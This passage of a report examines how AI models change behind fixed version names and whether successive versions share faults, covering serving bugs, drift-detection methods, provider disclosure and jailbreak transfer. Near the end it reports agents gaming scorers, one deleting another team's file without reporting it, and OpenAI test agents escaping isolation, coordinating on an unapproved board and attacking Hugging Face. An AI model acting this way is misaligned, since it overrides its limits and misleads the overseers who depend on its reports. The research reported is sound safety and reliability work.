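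Differences in hardware also limited the bugs' reach. Anthropic runs Claude on TPUs, Nvidia's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and two of the three bugs were specific to TPU servers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, who wondered whether this flexibility was worth the harm to development speed and customers' experience. Running three platforms gives Anthropic more code to get wrong, but it also keeps some mistakes from affecting all of its traffic.

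Anthropic normally releases changes to a small canary group first. That didn't catch these bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so the damage hardly showed in the company's tests. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. The first bug lasted 30 days before Anthropic deployed a fix, which took until 18 September to reach all of Bedrock.

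Even the repair changed the pinned models slightly. Anthropic replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation and said a few customers might benefit from readjusting a sampling setting.

### Changes confined to one product

In spring 2026 users again complained that Claude had got worse, but this time the cause was in Anthropic's own products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents:

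| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| System prompt instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Programs that called the same models directly through the API were unaffected. In Claude Code, choosing Sonnet 4.6 instead of Opus 4.6 did not affect which changes a user got.

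Users could have undone the first change, because Anthropic announced it in the product and offered a setting to raise the effort again, but most stayed on medium effort. A default can therefore keep a fleet uniform even when every customer can change it.

Anthropic had tested the instruction to write less for several weeks and found no problem, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop in performance for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company now promises to run broad tests for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually release any change that could make the model less capable.

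Claude Code has its own version numbers, and Anthropic fixed the reasoning bug in version 2.1.101. A user who had pinned Claude Code to a release from before 26 March would probably have avoided the bug. For users of such tools, pinning the tool may therefore matter as much as pinning the model.

The episode upset many paying customers. According to Fortune (2026), an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". InfoQ (2026) quotes a user who thought it deceptive to change a system prompt after publishing test results that relied on the old one. Others had noticed that Claude Code hands some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, so choosing Opus in such a tool doesn't guarantee that Opus does all the work. Users can see these handoffs only in detailed logs.

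xAI's chatbot Grok had more serious trouble with system prompts in 2025. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, count three incidents in which a modified prompt reached users of the social network X. xAI and its staff blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update. In May, for example, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions.

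The modified system prompts applied to everyone who used Grok on X, and none of these users could choose an earlier version. Companies that called Grok through xAI's API wrote their own system prompts, so the changes should not have affected them.

Chat products can also change substantially without such obvious symptoms. In the weeks before the November 2026 American midterm elections, *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) repeatedly asked chatbots to score the same presidential actions. After 25 days, scores from Gemini and several Claude settings had drifted by 0.46 to 0.62 on the study's measure. Mistral's had drifted by about 1.0, mostly because of a single mid-month change to its system. Mistral's drift was larger than the same-day differences between the Gemini and Claude scores and those of other models, which ranged from 0.67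 to 0.88.

### Detecting changes from outside

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues developed a cheap way for outsiders to detect when a model changes. They send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the most likely tokens. These log probabilities are more informative than the token alone, because a small change to the model can shift them without changing which token is most likely.

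The numbers vary a little even when nothing has changed, since requests run on different chips and alongside different requests from other customers. The test therefore compares averages. It takes each token's average log probability in two sets of replies, finds the difference between the two averages, and then averages these differences over all the tokens:

S = (|difference for token 1| + |difference for token 2| + …) / number of tokens

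Suppose the averages for three tokens are −0.4, −1.9 and −3.0 on Monday and −0.9, −1.2 and −4.8 on Tuesday. The differences are 0.5, 0.7 and 1.8, so S is 1.0. A difference of 1 means that a token's probability has risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7.

In laboratory tests on 290 altered versions of five open models, the method could detect a single step of further training. Checking a model every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

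The researchers then checked 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months. An endpoint here is one model at one provider. They compared each set of 24 replies with the 24 before it, and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints:

| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
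|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, or about one every 14 months. If OpenAI's endpoints had changed at that rate, the chance of finding no changes would have been about 0.3%, so they were probably more stable than most.

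New chips, different inference software, lower precision or an added system prompt can also shift the probabilities, so a suspected change doesn't prove that a provider replaced the weights. In one case at Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same but the text of the tokens changed, which probably meant a superficial change to the tokenizer, the program that converts between text and tokens. The researchers asked several providers what had happened. xAI and Fireworks didn't answer, Lambda and Nebius wouldn't give details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

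The test also misses some changes, partly because only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, return log probabilities. Anthropic and Google weren't among the ten providers. Faults that affect few requests are hard to catch too. When Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8% of requests, an hourly check would have encountered it about once every five days, and one odd reply has little effect on an average of 24 replies.

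In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) present a newer method that needs only the tokens a model returns. They look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. With randomness at its lowest setting, the model answers such a prompt sometimes with one token and sometimes with the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two answers disappears. They tried the method on 131 endpoints and could usually find suitable prompts, so customers could use it to watch many models that don't return log probabilities.

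Other researchers have noticed changes when they repeated their own experiments. Huang tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on moral dilemmas in June 2026 and again in August, using the same model name and command-line tool. At low reasoning effort, the model did some thinking in 59% of the June runs but none in August. It also began refusing to answer two dilemmas about veterinary medicine.

With thinking switched off, one measure of how much the order of answers affects the model's choice shrank by about half, from −0.176 to −0.091. This change is uncertain because the comparison used only 11 matched groups of questions. Another measure of bias was −0.273 both times, so someone who tracked only that measure would have concluded that the model hadn't changed.

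Anthropic promises fixed weights for this model, so the most likely explanation is a change in the serving layer, though Huang couldn't identify which part. By August, a company that had tested Sonnet 4.6 at low effort in June and then pinned it could have been using a model that no longer thought before answering. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were more stable, giving the same answers to at least 97.5% of questions repeated two to four weeks later.

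OpenAI's snapshots may change as well, but the evidence is mixed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used *gpt-4o-2024-08-06* to evaluate other AI agents and measured how strongly its judgments influenced their preferences. This influence averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The study concludes that OpenAI must have silently updated the model. But the result could also be exactly zero if the format of the answers had changed and the researchers' program could no longer read them.

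In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Of the four models tested in September 2025, Facchini could still reach only one under the same name a year later. That model still favoured founders from elite universities, but by about a fifth less than before.

### What providers tell their customers

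Customers often can't look up whether something around their model has changed. *Silent Updates* scores nine providers on 29 questions about disclosure, and the average score is 44% of the maximum. Eight of the nine keep a public changelog, but these cover new models and prices much more reliably than changes to existing models. Only two providers explicitly flag changes that affect safety.

None of the nine providers ties its content policy to a model version, so when a provider changes what its models may be used for, the new rules also apply to customers on old snapshots. None of the seven that also run a chatbot says which dated snapshot the chatbot uses.

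Customers also cannot confirm that a provider is serving the same system it described in its safety report. They could test the model themselves, but six of the nine providers have terms that either restrict benchmarking or ban competitive uses so broadly that the ban might cover benchmarking.

OpenAI and Cohere scored highest in the survey, at about 62% and 63%. One person assigned the scores, although a co-author checked the evidence for them. The survey measures what providers publish, not how often they make changes.

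Sophia Abraham and Ben Bucknall, who carried out the survey, propose that providers log every change to a system prompt, classifier, router or similar component within a fixed time. A log could shorten a fault, though it wouldn't prevent one. If a company's error rate had jumped on 29 August 2025, an entry for that day's load-balancing change would have given its engineers a possible cause to investigate.

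### Why customers can't delay every change

Providers have a good reason not to let customers postpone changes to safety filters. Suppose someone publishes a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. The provider can block that prompt within hours by updating a classifier. If customers could put off such updates for a week, anyone who wanted the instructions could open an account and choose the longest delay.

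This is a stronger argument than CrowdStrike had for sending its detection rules to everyone at once, because a customer with an outdated misuse filter can put everyone else at risk, while a company that delays detection rules mainly puts its own machines at risk. CrowdStrike now allows customers to delay those rules by up to 72 hours.

But the argument doesn't cover every kind of change. Delaying Anthropic's August 2025 sampling code by a month would have endangered nobody outside the company. The main objection to letting customers delay that kind of change is the cost of maintenance. A provider that offered ten snapshots and kept six versions of its serving software for each would have 60 combinations to maintain, or 180 if it used three kinds of chip.

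Providers can instead release even urgent changes in stages. Suppose a provider applied the imaginary filter from earlier, which wrongly blocks any text naming a common painkiller, to 1% of customers for the first hour. Pharmacies in that group would start getting refusals, and the provider could withdraw the filter before it affected the other 99%. The drawback is that real misuse would remain possible on most accounts for another hour.

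Staging works only if the provider can recognise the fault in the early group. Slightly worse answers are harder to detect than a sudden rise in refusals, which is partly why Anthropic did not catch its bugs in its canary group.

### Stronger pins than a snapshot

Customers who need more stability have several options, and each leaves something in common with other customers:

| Arrangement | What stays fixed | What customers still share |
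|---|---|---|
| Snapshot on the developer's API | Weights | Router, classifiers, sampling code, hardware |
| Same snapshot at several hosts | Weights | Faults in the model, and some of the developer's software |
| Open weights at a hosting company | Published weights, unless the host compresses or replaces them | The host's software and hardware, and faults in the model |
| Content-hashed version | The exact files of the deployment | The host's platform, and faults in the model |
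| Open weights on the customer's own servers | Weights, software, precision and filters | Faults in the model, and in any common software |

Using several hosts protects a customer against one company's mistakes, as Bedrock's customers found in 2025. But any of those hosts can still change something, so the customer may have to deal with more changes in total, each affecting a smaller part of its work.

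Open weights alone don't give customers much stability if another company runs the model. Of the 37 suspected changes that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found, 34 were on open-weight models. The weights were public, but customers couldn't see how the host was running them.

A content hash, the kind of fingerprint that lock files use, makes substitution easier to notice. The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. *Silent Updates* found no equivalent at any other provider or host in its sample. The customer still has to trust that Replicate runs the version it names, and a hash of the files doesn't cover the chips or the network around them.

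A cryptographic proof that a particular model produced an answer could remove some of that need for trust, but the technique is still too slow for everyday use. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues report that one method took several minutes to produce a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards.

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers controls every component in the first table of this section. It can test a new version of the inference software on one server before installing it on the rest, or keep the old version for as long as its hardware works. No provider can shut the model down or put a new filter in front of it.

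The company also has to buy or rent chips, write its own safety filters and respond to new attacks, which the provider would otherwise do. If it leaves its filters unchanged for a year to keep the system stable, people will have that year's newly published tricks for getting past them.

Self-hosting doesn't make its users independent of each other either. Many of them run their models with the same open-source programs, such as vLLM, so a bad release or a supply-chain attack could reach them all unless they use lock files and waiting periods. They may also have downloaded the same weights. If a thousand companies ran the bookkeeping agents imagined at the start of this report on their own servers, using copies of the same open model, the agents would still all delete their invoice tables on the same night.

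## Whether successive model versions share the same faults

The bookkeeping agents wouldn't all fail on the same night if half of them ran another version of the model that handled an empty customer field correctly. If that version also mistook invoices with an empty customer field for test data, running both would make no difference. The protection from mixing versions therefore depends on how often the versions fail on the same inputs.

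### Measuring joint failure

One way to measure this is to compare how often two versions, A and B, both fail with how often they would if their failures were independent:

joint-failure ratio = P(both fail) / (P(A fails) × P(B fails))

Suppose version A fails on 4% of inputs and version B on 5%. If the failures are independent, both versions fail on 0.2% of inputs (4% × 5%), and the ratio is 1. If half of B's failures are on inputs where A also fails, both fail on 2.5% of inputs, and the ratio is 12.5. In 10,000 invoices, that would mean 250 joint failures instead of 20.

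The ratio would be 0 if the versions never failed on the same input, and 20 if B failed on every input that A failed on. For comparison, Knight and Leveson's student programs failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their failures had been independent.

The highest possible ratio is 1 divided by the higher of the two failure rates. Two versions that each fail half the time can't have a ratio above 2, even if they fail on exactly the same inputs. It therefore helps to know what fraction of one version's failures also occur in the other. In the example, A fails on 50% of the inputs that B fails on, and this fraction plays roughly the same role as β in the worked model.

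### A bias that outlasted the models

Facchini's investment audit tested successive model versions for the same possible fault. A model read a pitch for an AI language-learning tool and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how many euros. The 216 profiles combined 36 names with six universities, three of them elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three less prestigious (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). The model received each profile 25 times, so one run took 5,400 requests.

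Facchini tested four models in September 2025, six in September 2026, and six again in October 2026. The October test added five pitches to the original one. The audit totaled 248,400 requests over 13 months.

In all 16 runs with the original pitch, founders from elite universities got more money on average. The same was true in October for 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini attributes this to developers training their models on similar data, which reflect investors' past preference for elite graduates.

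The size of the advantage varied, however. The table counts a refusal to invest as zero euros:

| Developer | Original and successor | Elite advantage, original | Elite advantage, successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol | €12,966 | €24,987 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash | €32,141 | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek | V3.1, V4 Pro | €31,421 | €75,055 |
| Mistral | Large 2411, Large 2512 | €24,084 | €19,691 |

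Only DeepSeek's change in this advantage passed the strictest statistical test. The form of DeepSeek's bias also changed. V3.1 funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and, when it invested, gave them €30,435 more. V4 Pro funded them 33 points more often but, when it invested, gave them only €9,403 more. An auditor who looked only at the amounts funded founders received would have concluded that the bias had shrunk by two-thirds, even though the overall advantage had more than doubled.

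Some of the other differences may be due to chance. Claude Fable 5.1's elite advantage rose by about €34,000 in five weeks, from about €37,000, although the model's name and Facchini's settings hadn't changed. With only one repeat per model, Facchini couldn't tell whether the model had changed or its results varied from run to run.

The audit is good evidence that a fault can survive a change of version, especially if it comes from data that all developers use. A fund that kept an old model and a fund that upgraded would both have favoured elite graduates. Some investors may consider this preference reasonable, and Facchini doesn't call it unfair, but an unwanted preference could presumably persist in the same way.

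It is much weaker evidence that two versions would do something destructive at the same time. The elite advantage is an average over thousands of decisions. It affects some founders a little and others a lot, it has no particular trigger, and a fund can still correct its later decisions after discovering it. The bookkeeping agents' defect has a single trigger and does its damage within hours. Two versions would fail together like that only if both reliably took the same harmful action on the same input. Identical average biases don't establish this, because two models could have them and still shortchange different founders.

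Facchini's models also only had to return a line of text. They had no tools, so they could not delete a file or send a payment.

Customers could not keep most of the original models for long:

| Original model | What happened to it | Notice given | Provider's stated minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Closes on 14 January 2027 | 3 months | 6 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Closed on 1 June 2026 | 3.5 months | None for stable models |
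| Mistral Large 2411 | Closed on 31 May 2026 | 3 months | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Left Together AI's serverless service on 14 May 2026 | Not known | 2 to 3 weeks |

Facchini also examined 43 passages from the documentation and contracts of the five developers and Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek models. None of the contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same or that the company would announce changes. The notice periods came from documentation that the companies can edit at any time, and all were shorter than a year. Mistral, like OpenAI, gave only half the notice it had promised. Facchini could not make this comparison for the other models.

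According to the documents, Anthropic's whole line of Fable models was unavailable to customers from 12 June to 1 July 2026. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it had the same weights but a new safety filter.

### How similar models' mistakes are

A much broader comparison covers models from many developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. They then counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer:

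| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same developer. The gap was 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm, after allowing for differences such as accuracy. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than the developer. By the study's formula, two models of average accuracy would give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong, compared with about 74% for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate.

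If this pattern has continued, customers who spread their work over the best models from several developers get less variety than they might expect. But errors in leaderboard answer keys could explain some of the pattern, because two good models that both give the right answer to a wrongly keyed question appear to have made the same mistake.

Models' errors can be much more similar when a developer builds one model from another. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.2 90B Vision gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong, which fits with Meta having based the second on the first. A developer that trains a successor from scratch may pass on fewer faults. Customers often can't tell from a version number which approach the developer took.

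Even models from different developers can share the same faults. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of all questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those questions, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. A customer who used one as a backup for the other would have had almost no protection on those questions.

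Agreement on errors leaves out how often both models fail, which the joint-failure ratio includes, but it shows whether they fail in the same way. For example, two versions might both mishandle an invoice with an empty customer field, one by deleting the table and the other by assigning the invoice to the wrong customer. Both have failed, but if the fleet is split evenly between them, only half of it has lost its data.

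Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but any whom the models wrongly marked down would have missed out on interviews at many firms.

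The earlier study *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models tested were wrong on 160 of more than 12,000 questions. Even if each model had been wrong 70% of the time, independent errors would have produced, on average, far less than one such question. On one of the 160, all 37 models chose the same wrong answer out of nine, and on six others, 36 of them did.

Shared errors also make it harder to test a replacement model. The travel agency described earlier planned to check the old emails that GPT-4o mini and GPT-6 Luna sorted differently. If both models mistook the same cancellation for a general question, nobody would check it. To find such cases, the agency would also have to check some of the emails that both models sorted the same way.

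Using one model to grade another has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that models used as graders overrated less accurate models, because the graders marked a wrong answer correct whenever they would have made the same mistake. Sometimes the graders especially overrated models from their own developer.

### Whether attacks on one version work on the next

Attackers can look for shared faults. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Someone who finds one for an old version can immediately try it on every other version that customers still use.

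Failure First's *New Models, Same Vulnerabilities*, an evaluation of Google's open-weight model Gemma 4, found that whether a new version shares earlier faults depends on the kind of attack. Attacks that build up over a conversation or hide a request inside layers of fiction had success rates 40 to 58 percentage points lower than before. But older jailbreaks from a standard collection worked as often as before, about 60% of the time. This single evaluation covers one family of models, and the results for other developers could be quite different.

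If the pattern is common, a fleet with both old and new versions would have some protection from the gradual attacks, since the new version would usually resist them. The older jailbreaks would work on both versions, so customers who stayed on the old one would be worse off overall, like Windows users who defer a security update.

A larger test could use attacks from public competitions run by the security company Gray Swan, in which people try to break AI models without knowing which model they are attacking. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, participants in November 2026 succeeded 157,308 times in 5.7 million attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Researchers could send each successful attack to the next version of the same model and count how many still work.

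### Large differences between versions from one developer

Gray Swan also tests how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work or doing something they shouldn't. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent told to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. If many agents did this on the same night, the result would be close to the failure imagined for the bookkeeping agents.

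The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan averages the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Models from the same developer got very different results:

| Developer | Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
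| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), but the difference between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon is far too large to be due to chance. Flash is Google's line of faster, cheaper models, so the two may differ in more than their age.

These results count against the idea that a new version always behaves much like the old one, and show that an upgrade or redirect can matter a great deal. Facchini reports that on 8 October 2026 Google began sending requests for *gemini-3.7-flash* to *gemini-3.8-flash*, the model that later did worst on Gray Swan's test. Gemini 3.7 Flash may have cheated just as often, but its customers could no longer choose to stay on it.

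Yet two models can have very different failure rates and still share many failures. If Gemini 4 Neon cheated only in situations where Gemini 3.8 Flash also cheats, both models would cheat in the same 8.0% of situations. The overlap would be 5.0% (62.8% × 8.0%) if their failures were independent, and zero if they never cheated in the same situation.

Similar failure rates don't show that two versions share the same faults either. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and counted a run as cheating if the model tried something prohibited or outside the task's scope. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The later GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The two models might have cheated on the same tasks or on different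 ones.

For each of these pairs, the overall rates allow a wide range of joint failure:

| Pair | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol (AISI) | 0% | 1.8% | 12.6% | 7.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 (Gray Swan) | 0% | 0.6% | 4.1% | 7.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon (Gray Swan) | 0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 1.6 |

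The Gemini row also shows how the ratio can mislead. For this pair, a seemingly small ratio of 1.6 would mean that Neon never failed without Flash failing too.

Results for each task would narrow these ranges. Gray Swan publishes its data by model and by environment, which would at least show whether two versions cheat in the same kinds of situation. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a more useful experiment, in which 22 models were given the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and each of the 1,518 runs was checked individually for cheating. Anyone with those records could count the tasks on which two models both cheated.

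That count would be rough, because each model attempted each task only once under each set of instructions. The count couldn't distinguish a task on which a model always cheats from one on which it cheats occasionally.

The experiment shows that the same remedy can affect models differently. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the overall rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But instructions of this sort increased cheating in four models. A company that added such a warning to all its agents' prompts might therefore reduce cheating in one version and increase it in another.

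### A test that would measure the overlap

A company could measure the overlap directly by running each input through both versions many times. For each input, it would multiply A's failure rate by B's. The average of these products over all inputs is the joint-failure rate, and dividing it by the product of the two versions' overall failure rates gives the ratio.

The repeats matter because a model can answer the same request differently each time. Suppose a company tests ten invoice formats, and both versions delete the table in 10% of runs. Two quite different patterns would fit:

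| Pattern | Joint-failure rate | Ratio | What happens to the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions always fail on one format and never on the others | 10% | 10 | Every agent fails when that format arrives |
| Both versions fail one time in ten on every format | 1% | 1 | About 10% of agents fail, whatever the format |

In the second pattern, mixing versions gives the fleet no extra protection, because even agents on the same version rarely fail together. Only the first pattern endangers the whole fleet at once, and a second version would help only if it handled that one format correctly.

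The company should also run version A a second time to see how often it repeats its own failures. If the second run of A repeats 80% of the failures from the first, and B repeats 75% of them, then B barely differs from A on these faults. The company should run the versions on the same days and in random order, as Facchini recommends for future audits, so that changes in the serving layer don't distort the comparison. It should score the results by checking what happened, such as whether the table still exists, because a model used as a grader may share the fault.

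The number of test inputs needed depends on how rare the failures are. With failure rates of 4% for version A and 5% for version B, a test of 1,000 inputs would produce about two joint failures if the versions failed independently and 25 if they shared half of B's failures, a difference that is easy to detect. But if each version failed on one input in 1,000 and they shared half of those failures, the company would need about 6,000 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing even one joint failure.

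Ordinary records may not contain the inputs that trigger failures. A year of invoices might not include an empty customer field, so both versions would pass. The company could add invoices with missing names, duplicate numbers or unfamiliar date formats, and report those results separately because they would exaggerate how often failures occur in normal use. The company would still miss any trigger nobody had thought of.

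Testing single inputs would also miss failures that spread between agents. In July 2026, according to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay isolated during a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to fool the scoring program. Agents in the test also escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, the company that hosts one of the leaderboards above. If agents can pass instructions to each other this way, an agent running a version without a fault might still copy the behaviour of an agent whose version has it.
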